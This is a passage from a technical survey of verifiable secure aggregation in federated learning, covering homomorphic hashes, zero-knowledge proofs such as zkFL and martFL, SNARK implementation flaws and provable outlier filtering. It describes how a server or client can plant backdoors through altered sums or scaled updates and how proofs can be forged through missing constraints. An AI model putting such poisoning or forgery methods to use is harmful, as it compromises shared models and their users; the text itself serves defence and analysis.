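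Clients can also check several rounds at once. Each client picks a random number $\alpha_r$ for every round $r$, hashes the combination $\sum_r \alpha_r s_r$ of the returned sums, and compares the result with the same combination of the rounds' hashes, $\prod_r h_r^{\alpha_r}$. If any of the sums is false, the check passes with probability at most about $1/q$. Verifying ten rounds then takes one long calculation instead of ten. However, the clients may train on a tampered model for up to ten rounds before they notice, and then have to go back to the last good one.

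Guo proves the repaired protocol secure even if the server colludes with some of the clients. With $N$ clients, of which at least $t$ must respond in every step, the number of colluding clients must be smaller than both $t$ and $2t - N$. The second limit guards against a server that shows different records to two groups of honest clients. Each record needs $t$ signatures. Colluding clients can sign both records, but each honest client signs only the one it sees, so with fewer than $2t - N$ colluding clients, at most one record can get enough signatures. With ten hospitals and $t = 8$, the protocol tolerates five colluding hospitals but only two dropouts. With $t = 6$, it tolerates four dropouts but only one colluding hospital. The clients also need a trusted public record of everyone's keys.

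Guo notes that this guarantee does not stop a dishonest client from poisoning the model through its own update, or from submitting numbers so large that the sum wraps around the modulus. Zero-knowledge proofs that each client's numbers lie within the agreed range could prevent the wraparound, but Guo considers them inefficient.

### LightVeriFL and the cost of hashing

Verification slows down when clients drop out after sending their updates, because the remaining clients still need the missing clients' hashes, which earlier protocols recovered one at a time. LightVeriFL (Buyukates, So and colleagues, 2024) recovers the combined hash of all the missing clients in one step. It needs only one server, which may be malicious, and its hashes and commitments have the same length for every model.

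Qin and colleagues measured how long verification takes, excluding training, masking and aggregation. The times below are in seconds per round.

| Model | Generating proofs | Combining proofs | Verifying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 36.48 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 38.56 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 492.22 | 15.12 | 10.05 | 517.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,808.99 | 53.27 | 71.90 | 1,934.16 |

All three are image-recognition networks, and none is large by current standards. Verification took about 39 seconds per round for ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, and 32 minutes for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. It added only 1.31 KB of traffic. Almost all the time went into generating proofs, because the hash needs an exponentiation for every parameter. At roughly 0.15 milliseconds per parameter, the ten institutions with their 25 million parameters would need more than an hour per round,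 and a language model with 8 billion parameters would take about two weeks.

Qin and colleagues timed their own implementation of LightVeriFL on a single computer, to compare it with a much faster method they had developed. A better implementation could be considerably faster, since the exponentiations are independent and can run in parallel. But the work would still grow in proportion to the model's size.

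### Returning to projections in 2026

A projection needs only a multiplication and an addition per parameter, which takes far less computation than an exponentiation. Several designs from 2026 therefore use projections again, with other measures meant to stop the server from exploiting the vector.

Zhou divides the server's work between two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the update. The client sends one part to a computation server and generates the other from a key it shares with a verification server. The verification server can generate that second part itself, so the client uploads no more than it would without any protection. The servers add up the tags in the same way. With 20,000 parameters, the client's work takes 18 milliseconds and verification takes 9.5 milliseconds. The clients must trust the two servers not to collude, and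 Zhou assumes that no client helps either server to forge a result.

Zhou's protocol also covers the starting model. Each of the two servers sends the clients a random seed, and the clients generate the starting parameters from both seeds. Neither server can steer the result unless they collude. Zhou suggests downloading pretrained models from a trusted public source. This protects against tampering by the server, but not against a backdoor already in the published model.

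In *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each client adds two hidden projections to its update, along with a value that ties the update to its context, and then encrypts it. Three servers with different roles do all the checking, so a client can disconnect as soon as it has uploaded its update, which suits phones. But the client verifies nothing itself and has to trust that the servers do not all conspire. A group of hospitals that doubts its server might not want to rely on two more.

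*FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) relies on Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers yields an encryption of their sum. The server can therefore add up the updates but cannot read them or the total. FOVA also lets the clients verify that the decrypted total is correct, even if the server is actively malicious. Each client sends one message per round, and the protocol is up to a thousand times faster than the closest earlier ones. The full guarantee requires every client to take part, because otherwise the server could leave out a client's update and the omission would look like a dropout.

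Hiding the total from the server also helps protect against backdoors. The server cannot fine-tune a model it cannot read, and it cannot reconstruct training data from the clients' combined update to help it plant a backdoor. This protection ends if a client passes the model on, and it does not suit projects in which the server is supposed to release the model.

EIFL gets by with one server and a projection vector that is not secret. The clients choose the vector only after the server has given its answer:

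1. The clients send signed, masked updates, and the server returns their sum $\tilde{s}$, which still contains the masks.
2. Each client hashes $\tilde{s}$ with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and uses the result as the seed for a random vector $V$. Clients that received the same $\tilde{s}$ get the same $V$ without having to talk to each other.
3. Each client projects its own update onto $V$, masks the resulting number, signs it and sends it to the others through the server.
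4. The clients remove the masks from $\tilde{s}$ and from the total of the projections, and check that the two match.

If the server changes $\tilde{s}$, it also changes $V$ in a way it cannot control. But the server knows the honest $\tilde{s}$, so it can test false sums on its own before sending one. Each passes with probability $1/p$, so the server can expect to succeed after about $p$ attempts, whereas with a secret vector it would have only one. Liao and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they argue that the server would have to search through all possible vectors. EIFL is safe only if $p$ is too large for anyone to make about $p$ attempts, so $p$ should again be a prime of about 128 bits.

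Making the vector public does not protect against collusion either. If the server adds a change $e$ to the sum, a colluding client can add $V \cdot e$ to the projection it reports, and the two sides match again. Liao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that clients do not submit false information to help the server. EIFL does protect clients against a leaked or stolen vector.

With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the check took each client only about 0.17 seconds out of roughly 9 seconds for the whole protocol, and added less than 8 KB of traffic. If clients drop out between steps 1 and 3, traffic rises because the server must send their full masked updates to the remaining clients, which need them to subtract the missing clients' contributions.

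Any of these protocols may still have undiscovered flaws. VeriFL needed its repair two years after publication. Zhou reports that VerSA also has known problems and that researchers have broken VOSA, a similar protocol. The flaws have been in the masks, keys and messages around the hash equation, not in the equation itself.

### Any change to the sum

Once a client has verified the sum, it can calculate the next global model itself, because it already has the previous model and knows the agreed formula. It does not need to accept a finished model from the server, so the server cannot insert anything later in the round.

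This is enough to stop attacks that rewrite the average, such as DABS, at the first altered model. Except with negligible probability, the check detects any change to the average, even the smallest possible change to a single parameter.

A failed check means that the returned vector is not the sum of the updates behind the signed hashes or tags, so the client should not train on it. The failure is not evidence of a backdoor, because the check also fails after a software error, a lost update, or a dishonest client signing a wrong hash in a protocol that doesn't catch this. A backdoor already in one of the signed updates still passes the check.

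## Proving the aggregation step in zero knowledge

Homomorphic hashes and commitments can check a sum because they preserve addition. They cannot check a rule that compares updates with each other and discards some of them. A zero-knowledge proof can cover such rules too, because a server can express any fixed calculation as a circuit. In zkFL, Wang and colleagues began with the simplest rule, the sum. (A different system from 2025 has the same name and deals with filtering suspicious updates.)

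### One round of zkFL

zkFL is meant to stop a server that drops, replaces or invents updates. It does not hide the updates from the server. A round has four steps:

1. Each client $i$ trains the model and obtains its update $u_i$. It picks a random number $r_i$ and computes the Pedersen commitment $C_i = g^{u_i} h^{r_i}$. It does this separately for every parameter, so $C_i$ is really a list as long as the model. The client signs the list and sends $u_i$, $r_i$, $C_i$ and the signature $\sigma_i$ to the server.
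2. The server adds up the updates to get $s = \sum_i u_i$, multiplies the commitments to get $C = \prod_i C_i$, and generates a proof $\pi$.
3. The server sends $s$, $C$ and $\pi$ to the clients.
4. Each client verifies $\pi$ and goes on training with $s$ only if the proof is valid.

The public statement and the secret witness are

$$\text{statement} = (C_1, \sigma_1, \dots, C_n, \sigma_n, C), \qquad \text{witness} = (u_1, r_1, \dots, u_n, r_n, s)$$

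and the circuit accepts them if three conditions hold:

- (i) $C_i = g^{u_i} h^{r_i}$ for every client $i$
- (ii) $s = \sum_i u_i$
- (iii) $\sigma_i$ is a valid signature by client $i$

A server that changes an honest client's update in the witness violates the first condition, unless it can open the client's commitment to the changed update. If it also changes the commitment, it needs a new signature from that client. If it adds the updates incorrectly, it violates the second condition.

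### The missing link to the model

These conditions don't constrain the model that the clients receive. The sum $s$ is part of the witness, which the clients never see, so the proof stays valid whatever the server sends with it. A server could add up the updates correctly, generate a valid proof, and then send the clients a different vector $s'$ that contains a backdoor.

The commitment $C$ does not help, for two reasons. First, it appears in the statement but in none of the three conditions, so the server can write any value there. Second, even if $C$ is the correct product, a client cannot check $s'$ against it without the total of the random numbers, $R = \sum_i r_i$, which the server does not send. In the small group from the first section, with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$ modulo 23, two clients with the updates 4 and 3 had the commitments 6 and 13, whose product is 9. The true sum is 7, with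 $R = 8$. But 9 is also a commitment to 10, because $2^{10} \cdot 3^9$ is 9 modulo 23, so a client that receives the false sum 10 and the commitment 9 has no reason to reject them.

Wang and colleagues argue that the proof fails if the server drops, replaces or adds an update. This is true for the sum inside the witness, but they do not consider a server that proves one sum and sends a different one.

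The server can close the gap by also sending $R$ and the list of signed commitments. Each client then checks the signatures and tests, for every parameter, whether

$$g^{s} h^{R} = \prod_i C_i$$

In the example, the true sum passes because $2^7 \cdot 3^8$ is 9, and the false sum fails because $2^{10} \cdot 3^8$ is 3. In a large group, the server cannot find another $R$ that fits a false sum without computing $\log_g h$. The clients learn nothing from $R$ about individual updates beyond their sum. With this check, which is a homomorphic hash with a random factor added, the clients no longer need the zero-knowledge proof.

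A more complicated aggregation rule does need the proof. The remedy is to include the model, or a hash of it, in the statement being proved and add a condition that ties it to the calculation. Each client then hashes the model it received and verifies the proof against that hash. *LiFeChain* (2025), a design for small connected devices, has a security theorem that covers the output itself. Its clients commit to their updates with ordinary hashes, and the circuit recomputes every hash. To pass off a false output, a server would have to prove a false calculation on the real inputs or find other inputs with the same hashes. Like the protocols in the previous section, the theorem assumes that the sum never wraps around the modulus.

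zkFL's proof also holds for whatever list of commitments the server puts in the statement, so a server that omits a client's update together with its commitment still gets a valid proof. The signatures cover the commitments but not the round number, so the server could also reuse an update from an earlier round. And the rule is narrow. Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, point out that zkFL proves only unweighted sums. Clients can get around this by multiplying their updates by their numbers of examples before they commit. Onobhayedo and Oamen propose a proof that would also cover weights, dropouts and filtering, but they have not built it.

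### What zkFL costs

Wang and colleagues tested zkFL with 1 to 32 clients on image recognition and word prediction. They used the Halo2 proof system and computed the commitments on the elliptic curve Curve25519. The models were as accurate as those trained without zkFL, but each round took much longer.

Each client took 10–20 minutes to compute its commitments for ResNet18 (11.2 million parameters) and 25–45 minutes for ResNet34 (21.3 million). For ResNet50 (23.5 million), the server took 54.72 minutes to generate the proof, and verification took about half as long. Proof generation and verification together therefore add about 82 minutes to each round, or nearly six days over 100 rounds, excluding the time to compute commitments.

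The shorter verification time, 27 minutes per round, is impractical for a phone and inconvenient for a hospital, though Wang and colleagues consider it practical for clients with limited resources. It is also far longer than the milliseconds people usually associate with SNARKs. Verification is slow partly because the verifier has to read the whole statement, which contains a commitment for every parameter of every client, and partly because Halo2 in its original form belongs to a family of proofs that need no trusted setup but take longer to verify. *Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol that uses proofs from the same family, states that proof size is proportional to the logarithm of the vector's length, and that the work of both prover and verifier is proportional to the length itself.

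Wang and colleagues estimated the proof sizes rather than measuring them. Using each model's parameter count and figures from the original Halo2 paper, they estimated 299 KB for ResNet18 and 628 KB for ResNet50. These estimates grow in proportion to the model, whereas a single proof of this kind should grow by only a few dozen bytes when the model doubles in size. The real size could be much smaller, unless the circuit is so large that the server has to split it into many proofs.

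The commitments take up far more space than the proof. A point on Curve25519 takes 32 bytes and a parameter usually takes four, so a list of commitments is eight times as large as the update it hides. In the earlier example of ten institutions with a model of 25 million parameters, each institution had to download 900 MB of the others' updates per round to repeat the sum itself. To check zkFL's statement, each would have to download 7.2 GB of the others' commitments.

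### One commitment for the whole update

The slow part of a Pedersen commitment is computing the random factor $h^{r}$. To hide the update perfectly, $r$ has to range over the whole group, so on Curve25519 it is a number of about 252 bits. The textbook method of exponentiation takes one squaring for each bit and one multiplication for each bit that is 1, or about 380 operations. The update might have only 16 bits after rounding, so $g^{u}$ needs about 24 more. Each parameter therefore takes about 400 group operations, and 25 million parameters require 10 billion. Precomputed tables reduce this number, but it remains large. The times for ResNet18 average 54–107 microseconds per parameter.

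A vector commitment is the homomorphic hash from the previous section with a single random factor for the whole update:

$$C_i = h^{r_i} \prod_{j=1}^{d} g_j^{u_{i,j}}$$

Here $u_{i,j}$ is the change that client $i$ proposes to parameter $j$. The software can process all the exponents together, one bit at a time, squaring the running product once per bit. That takes 16 squarings for the whole vector and an average of eight multiplications per parameter. The computation falls to about a fiftieth, and the 800 MB list of commitments shrinks to 32 bytes. Multiplying the clients' commitments still gives a commitment to the sum, so the check with $R$ works as before.

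How much time this saves depends on the software. A change of −3 becomes $q - 3$ modulo $q$, again a 252-bit exponent, unless the program computes $g_j^3$ and inverts it. The LightVeriFL implementation that Qin and colleagues timed also produced one short hash per update, yet it took 30 minutes for ResNet-18, longer than zkFL took for its commitments.

Some other designs already use a single commitment. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) commits to all of a model's weights with a 48-byte value, using a scheme that requires a trusted setup. Armadillo's proofs also work on vector commitments and can show, for instance, that two committed vectors have a certain inner product. For 25 million parameters, such a proof would be smaller than 2 KB. Lesaignoux and colleagues, by contrast, commit to every parameter separately, as zkFL does.

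### Recursive proofs

Wang and colleagues suggest using recursive proofs to reduce the overhead further. The server splits the model into, say, 1,000 parts and generates a proof for each. It then generates another proof, whose circuit runs the verification algorithm on the 1,000 proofs and accepts if all are valid. The clients verify only this last proof.

The server can prove the parts on different machines, none of which needs enough memory for the whole circuit. It can also use a proof system with fast proof generation for the parts and one with fast verification for the last step. But its total work does not shrink, because it still has to prove every part and also that the proofs of the parts were verified. The clients depend on every proof system in the chain. If the last one requires a trusted setup, they have to trust that setup, even if the other proofs are sound.

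Recursion could also help clients that join late. If each round's proof includes a check of the previous round's proof, a phone that first takes part in round 300 can verify the whole history with one proof. To keep the statement short, the server can move the commitments into the witness and make only a hash of the list public. Each client then needs evidence that its own commitment is on the list.

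### Leaving verification to a blockchain

Wang and colleagues also describe a version of zkFL in which clients leave verification to the miners of a blockchain, the computers that maintain its public record. The server sends the miners the commitments and the proof. If the proof is valid, the miners record a hash of $C$, which clients in the next round look up before they start training.

Clients have to wait until the blockchain entry is final. Wang and colleagues put this wait at about an hour on Bitcoin and 15 minutes on Ethereum. Over 100 rounds, that adds up to more than four days on Bitcoin or 25 hours on Ethereum. For ResNet50, waiting for Ethereum would take less time than the 27 minutes a client needs to verify the proof, and the client's processor would be free in the meantime. Recording only the hash is also much cheaper than storing the model. On Ethereum, storing a 1 MB model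 would take 625 million units of gas, the measure by which the network charges for work, while a hash takes 20,000.

The miners still need all the commitments, which come to several gigabytes per round for ten clients and ResNet50. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping them in decentralised storage. A client can compare the hash on the blockchain with the $C$ it received from the server, but it still can't tell whether the model matches $C$.

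### martFL and the choice of weights

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *martFL*, designed a proof for a data market. The server is a buyer that wants a good model, and it pays each client according to the weight $k_i$ of its update. The buyer proves that it calculated

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \sum_i k_i u_i$$

The old model, the new model and the weights are part of the public statement, and only the updates are secret. A client can therefore compare the model in the statement with the one it received, which it cannot do in zkFL.

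The proof does not cover how the buyer chose the weights. To choose them, the buyer encrypts a reference update of its own and sends it to the clients. Each client combines it with its own update and returns an encrypted similarity score. The buyer decrypts the scores, sorts them into clusters and discards the worst. Li, Liu and colleagues leave these steps out because the circuit would become too large, and because payment depends only on the weights. The buyer has to commit to the weights before it sees the updates themselves, so it cannot take an update and then refuse to pay.

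This makes sense for billing, where the buyer wants the best model for its money. Li, Liu and colleagues assume a buyer that follows the protocol but wants to pay less. But a server that wants to plant a backdoor could give an accomplice's update 90% of the weight and truthfully prove that it did. The clients would see the 90% in the statement but could not tell whether the scores justified it.

The updates in the proof must also be the ones the clients submitted. In martFL's proving scheme, the buyer itself computes the commitment to the updates. If it could pick the updates freely, it could choose ones that produce any model it likes. The clients commit to their updates before the buyer scores them, and the guarantee depends on linking those commitments to the one in the proof.

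To save work, martFL checks only a random sample of the parameters. The buyer first publishes the new model, and the clients' random numbers then determine the sample. The function that turns these numbers into a sample is so slow to compute that the last client to submit a number cannot try out several first. If the server has altered a fraction $f$ of the parameters, the probability that a sample of $c$ parameters contains none of the altered ones is about $(1-f)^c$.

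Sampling parameters always catches a server that alters every one, but a backdoor may need to alter only a few, as in the DABS attack, which replaced a narrow part of the network. Suppose the server alters 25,000 of 25 million parameters, or 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 misses them 37% of the time, and the clients need to sample about 4,600 to catch the server with 99% probability. A server that repeats the attack in many rounds will probably fail the check eventually, but one that alters the model only in the last round has to evade detection only once.

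Sampling keeps martFL's costs low. martFL generates its proof with Groth16, a SNARK with very short proofs that requires a trusted setup. A program on the Ethereum blockchain verifies the proof, and each of its functions ran in less than 0.1 seconds and cost less than a quarter of a US cent. The cost does not depend on model size.

### Missing constraints

All these guarantees assume that the software implements the proof system correctly. A developer writes a circuit as instructions for computing each value in the witness and constraints that the proof enforces. If a constraint is missing, an honest server still computes the right values, so ordinary tests pass, but a dishonest server can change its copy of the instructions and insert any value. Missing constraints are the most common serious flaw in SNARK software. zkFL has this flaw in its written description, where $C$ appears in the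 statement but in none of the conditions.

Zcash, which hides the amounts and parties in its payments, had such a flaw in its Halo2 circuit. According to BlockSec (2026), it went unnoticed for over four years despite several audits. Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, as reported in The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*.

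The flaw was in a component that multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a number. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54496* explains that the software wrote the point's coordinates into the circuit without requiring them to match the value fixed earlier, so a prover could substitute another point. Checking a client's signature inside a circuit usually involves multiplying the client's public key in this way. With the faulty component, a server could substitute its own key, sign an invented update, and prove that the signature was the client's.

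Zcash's developers have fixed the flaw, but Schneier (2026) notes in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* that nobody can know whether anyone exploited it. The proofs hide the information that would show this. Federated learning has the same problem, because a forged proof passes verification and the clients have no reason to look further.

Recursive proofs add software that can fail. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditor found a missing check in a library of OpenVM, a system that proves ordinary programs ran correctly. The flaw let a prover forge any equation between pairings, the operation on which Groth16 verification relies. A program that used this library to verify Groth16 proofs would have accepted false ones. The verifier's software can also be faulty. In October 2026, the makers of SP1, a similar system, fixed a flaw that could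 make its verifier accept invalid proofs, according to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026). Fixing such a flaw requires every client, not just the server, to update its software.

### Attacks on the Fiat–Shamir transformation

Many SNARKs are built from an interactive protocol in which the verifier sends random numbers, called challenges, and the prover must commit to its values before seeing them. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the interaction by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of everything it has committed to so far. EIFL uses the same idea when its clients derive their projection vector from a hash of the masked sum.

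The hash must include every value the challenge is meant to test. In the previous section, a server that knew the vector $v = (10, 7)$ could replace the true sum (9, 13) with (16, 3), because both have the same projection. If the challenge is a hash of the sum, the server must choose a sum before it knows $v$. If a programmer leaves the sum out of the hash, the server can compute $v$ first and then choose a false sum to match. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for proving the scores used in training language models, states that the hash must cover the whole public statement and all the prover's earlier messages before the prover derives any challenge.

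Experienced developers have broken this rule. In March 2026, OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* described attacks on six systems that prove the execution of programs. In each, the prover could choose a value after seeing the challenge and so prove false statements. Rekt News' *Default Settings* adds that every fix took one or two lines of code. To show how serious the flaw was, OtterSec challenged readers to submit a valid proof that they had found positive whole numbers with $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$, although none exist. The blockchain Solana had a similar problem in a program for confidential payments, whose developers had left one value out of the hash, according to the security firm zkSecurity. The developers disabled the program, and nobody found any sign of an attack.

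Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked the transformation itself. Cryptographers justify it by treating the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. This reasoning had long been known to fail for some artificial protocols, but their attack broke GKR, a standard protocol, even with a hash that covers everything it should. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) states the result precisely: for every hash function, there is a circuit designed around that function for which the system accepts a false statement.

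Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, expects no practical attacks from this, because the circuits are still highly contrived. In federated learning, the risk depends on who writes the circuit. A circuit that adds up updates is short enough for the clients to read, and they can insist on one they have agreed on. A large circuit that the server supplies and nobody else has examined could contain a trap.

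Computer-checked proofs of security reduce the risk of such errors, but they cover only part of a system. The paper on GKR includes a computer-checked proof that the interactive protocol is sound. That proof doesn't cover the Fiat–Shamir transformation, and applying it to working software also requires trusting the compiler and the libraries.

### A warning about a widely used curve

The mathematics behind these proofs can also fail. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that many SNARKs use, "should now be treated as insecure". Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considers the curve vulnerable to today's computers. White notes in *Assume it's cooked* that the foundation has not explained the weakness or said what an attack would cost. The foundation's Justin Drake thinks there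 is a real chance that someone could empty Tornado Cash, a payment service holding about $491 million, with a single forged proof.

martFL is probably affected, because it verifies proofs with Ethereum's built-in pairing functions, which in 2023 supported only BN254. zkFL's commitments use a different curve. Tornado Cash cannot change its program, but a federated learning project can switch to another curve before the next round. Its old proofs are harder to replace. Once forgery is possible, a proof on the old curve is convincing only if the clients can show that they received it earlier.

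If the clients have kept the signed commitments and the models, they can ask the server for new proofs of past rounds after a repair. The server can supply these only if it has also kept the individual updates, which many projects would rather delete to protect the clients' data. For a plain sum, the clients can avoid this problem by checking the product of the commitments directly. This check uses no circuit or Fiat–Shamir challenge, and the clients can repeat it at any time from the commitments, the sum and $R$.

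## Proving that suspicious updates were filtered as agreed

A correctly computed average can contain a backdoor that came from a client. Suppose again that a parameter starts at 2.00 and that three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. The client with 100 examples wants the parameter to become 3.00. The other two submit changes of −0.1 and +0.2, which together add 0.09 to the weighted average. The first client guesses this contribution and submits +9.1. Because it holds a tenth of the examples, its update adds 0.91, bringing the total change to 1.00. The server can still truthfully prove that it averaged the signed updates.

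Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, did the same with whole networks. One of the 30 clients in a round trained a backdoor into its copy of a digit-recognition model and multiplied its update by 30. This put the backdoor into the global model in that one round. On CIFAR-10, with 40 clients per round, multiplying the update by 100 had the same effect.

Robust aggregation rules reduce or remove the influence of outlier updates. Since a dishonest server could falsify the filtering, its proof has to cover that step as well as the averaging.

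### The cost of proving a comparison

Most robust rules compare numbers, which is awkward in arithmetic modulo $q$ because the numbers wrap around, so none is larger than another. To prove that $a \ge b$, a prover has to show that $a - b$ is a small non-negative number. It splits the difference into binary digits, shows that each digit $x$ is 0 or 1 by proving $x(x-1) = 0$, and shows that the digits, weighted by powers of two, add up to the difference. For 24-bit numbers, this range proof takes about 25 constraints, whereas a multiplication takes one.

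The coordinate-wise median, a common robust rule, takes the middle value of each parameter separately. With ten institutions and 25 million parameters, the server would have to prove at least nine comparisons per parameter, or 225 million comparisons and more than five billion constraints in every round. Krum keeps the single update that is closest to its nearest neighbours, which requires the distance between every pair of updates. For 100 clients, the server has to compute 4,950 distances, each with one multiplication per parameter, and then sort them.

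Clustering is also difficult to prove because an ordinary clustering program stops when its groups no longer change, while a circuit has a fixed size and must include the largest number of repetitions that any data could require. Divisions and square roots take extra work to prove because they often produce results that aren't whole numbers. The prover has to supply a rounded result and prove, with more comparisons, that it is close enough.

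A rule is much cheaper to prove if it makes one or two comparisons per client instead of several per parameter.

### Filtering by direction

Lesaignoux and colleagues designed such a rule. Some of them had earlier developed FLAegis, a defence that works well but relies on steps too expensive to prove. The new rule accepts an update if it points in roughly the same direction as the average of all the updates. It measures this by cosine similarity:

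$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $x \cdot y$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|x\|$ is the norm, or length, of $x$. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The server sees the updates themselves, while the clients and any outside auditors see only commitments and proofs. A round goes as follows:

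1. Each client divides its update by its length $\ell_i$, multiplies the result by $2^\lambda$ and rounds it to a vector $x_i$ of whole numbers. It commits to $\ell_i$ and to every entry of $x_i$, signs the commitments together with the round number, and publishes them on a bulletin board. The server also receives the openings.
2. The server adds up the normalised updates to get the reference $s = \sum_i x_i$ and computes the inner product $s \cdot x_i$ for each client.
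3. It accepts the clients whose similarity to $s$ is at least a public threshold $T$.
4. It restores the accepted updates to their original lengths, averages them and proves that it carried out every step correctly.

All the vectors have the same length in step 2, so a client cannot pull the reference towards its own update by making that update huge. The server cannot substitute another reference either, because anyone can combine the published commitments into a commitment to $s$.

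Normalising also simplifies the threshold test. Every $x_i$ has length $2^\lambda$, apart from rounding, so multiplying out the fraction and squaring both sides turns $\cos(s, x_i) \ge T$ into

$$(s \cdot x_i)^2 \ge T^2 \cdot 2^{2\lambda} \cdot \|s\|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad s \cdot x_i \ge 0$$

The test no longer contains a division or a square root, since $\|s\|^2$ is a sum of squares. The second condition is needed because squaring removes the minus sign from updates that point the wrong way.

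For example, take $T = 0.8$ and three vectors of length 5 (in place of $2^\lambda$): (4, 3), (3, 4) and (−4, −3). Their sum is (3, 4), with squared length 25, so the right-hand side is 0.64 × 25 × 25 = 400. The inner products are 24, 25 and −24, and their squares are 576, 625 and 576. All three exceed 400, but the third client fails because its inner product is negative.

The test does not check an update's length, and step 4 restores the original length of accepted updates. With a threshold of 0.903, the value in the researchers' prototype, an update can pass even if a component up to 43% of its length points in a direction the attacker chooses. If the update is ten times as long as an honest one, that component can be more than four times as long as an honest update. The protocol limits lengths to a public range to prevent overflow, but it does not compare them across clients.

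### Hiding which clients failed

For each client, the server commits to a bit $\delta_i$, which is 1 if it accepts the update and 0 if it rejects it. It then proves that either the bit is 1 and both conditions hold, or the bit is 0 and at least one condition fails. To hide which case applies, the server combines a genuine proof of the true case with a simulated proof of the other. The verifier can tell that one of the proofs is genuine, but not which one.

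Clients therefore never learn whether the server rejected their updates or how many others it rejected. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide this because an attacker could otherwise adjust its updates from round to round until they barely passed.

The server next computes the sum of the accepted updates for each parameter $j$:

$$S_j = \sum_i \delta_i\, \ell_i\, x_{i,j}$$

To turn $S_j$ into an average, it has to divide by the number of accepted clients, $m = \sum_i \delta_i$, without revealing $m$. It commits to the rounded average $z_j$ and proves that

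$$-m \le 2(m z_j - S_j) \le m$$

which means that $z_j$ is within one half of $S_j / m$. If five updates add up to 17, for instance, the average 3 passes because 2 × (15 − 17) = −4, and 4 fails because 2 × (20 − 17) = 6.

Hiding $m$ takes two range proofs for every parameter, which brings back the proving work that the rule was meant to avoid. The numbers in these proofs are small, at most twice the number of clients, but there are millions of proofs. If $m$ were public, the server could open the sums and the clients could do the division.

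Finally, the server opens the commitments to the averages $z_j$, so the clients can check that the model they receive is the one in the proof. The zkFL protocol of Wang and colleagues lacked this check.

### The soundness theorem

The theorem of Lesaignoux and colleagues states that their protocol achieves aggregation soundness, so a server cannot pass off a result that departs from the public rule, except with negligible probability. The public record also reveals nothing about individual updates or rejections beyond what the released model and the submission records imply. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

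- The commitments are hiding and binding.
- The proof systems are complete, zero-knowledge and knowledge-sound, meaning that only a prover that knows a valid witness can convince the verifier.
- The Fiat–Shamir transformation is secure if one treats the hash as a random function.
- Nobody can forge a client's signature, each signature covers the session and round, and each client can submit only once per round.
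- The bulletin board keeps every entry unchanged and fixes one final set of submissions for each round.
- Either the server does not collude with a client to accept a wrongly normalised update, or every client proves that its update has the right length.

The last assumption matters because a vector of twice the proper length has twice the inner product with $s$, and so can pass with half the required similarity. Normally the server checks the lengths, but this doesn't protect against a server that is helping the client. Clients can instead prove that the squared length of $x_i$ lies between $(2^\lambda - \sqrt{d}/2)^2$ and $(2^\lambda + \sqrt{d}/2)^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This range allows for rounding, which moves each entry by at most one half and so changes the length by at most $\sqrt{d}/2$.

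The filter can keep out poisoned updates only under the separate assumption that at most half of the clients are malicious. Suppose two malicious clients submit (−4, −3) and (−3, −4), and one honest client submits (4, 3). The sum is now (−3, −4), and the honest client's inner product with the sum is −24. The server rejects the honest client, as the rule requires, and can prove that it did so correctly, but the honest client does not find out that it was rejected.

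The arithmetic must also never wrap around the modulus, because a wrapped value could make a failing update appear to pass. For $N$ clients, this requires

$$d^2 \cdot N^2 \cdot 2^{8\lambda} < q/2$$

With about 1,000 clients ($2^{10}$), a million parameters ($2^{20}$) and a 256-bit $q$, the left-hand side is $2^{60 + 8\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ can be at most 24, which gives ample precision for model updates. The prototype uses a smaller group, a 224-bit curve, with $\lambda = 23$. For these values, the formula guarantees safety only if the number of parameters times the number of clients stays below about 740,000.

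### How well the filter works

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten characters, artificial tabular data and the sentiment of tweets, with 10–40% of the clients malicious. They used a fixed threshold, which someone has to choose in advance. The protocol can instead use the clients' average similarity, but this could exclude up to half of the honest clients when there is no attack.

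On the handwritten characters, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the six attacks. Under the sixth, Min-sum, the share of correctly classified clients fell from about 0.91 with 10% malicious clients to 0.81 with 40%. The model's accuracy mostly stayed between 0.81 and 0.83, compared with 0.8312 for plain averaging without an attack.

Across the three datasets, the attacks reduced the new rule's accuracy by an average of 2.67 percentage points. FLAegis, which is impractical to prove, lost 1.82 points, so restricting the rule to provable steps increased the loss by less than one point. The median lost 2.82 points and Krum lost 4.14. The new rule's lead over the median is too small to mean much, since it varied between datasets. On the tweets, an attack called STATOPT reduced the new rule's accuracy to about 75% when 40% of clients were malicious, while the median and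 Krum stayed near 79%. Three other detection methods lost between 10 and 22 points on average, because each failed badly under at least one attack.

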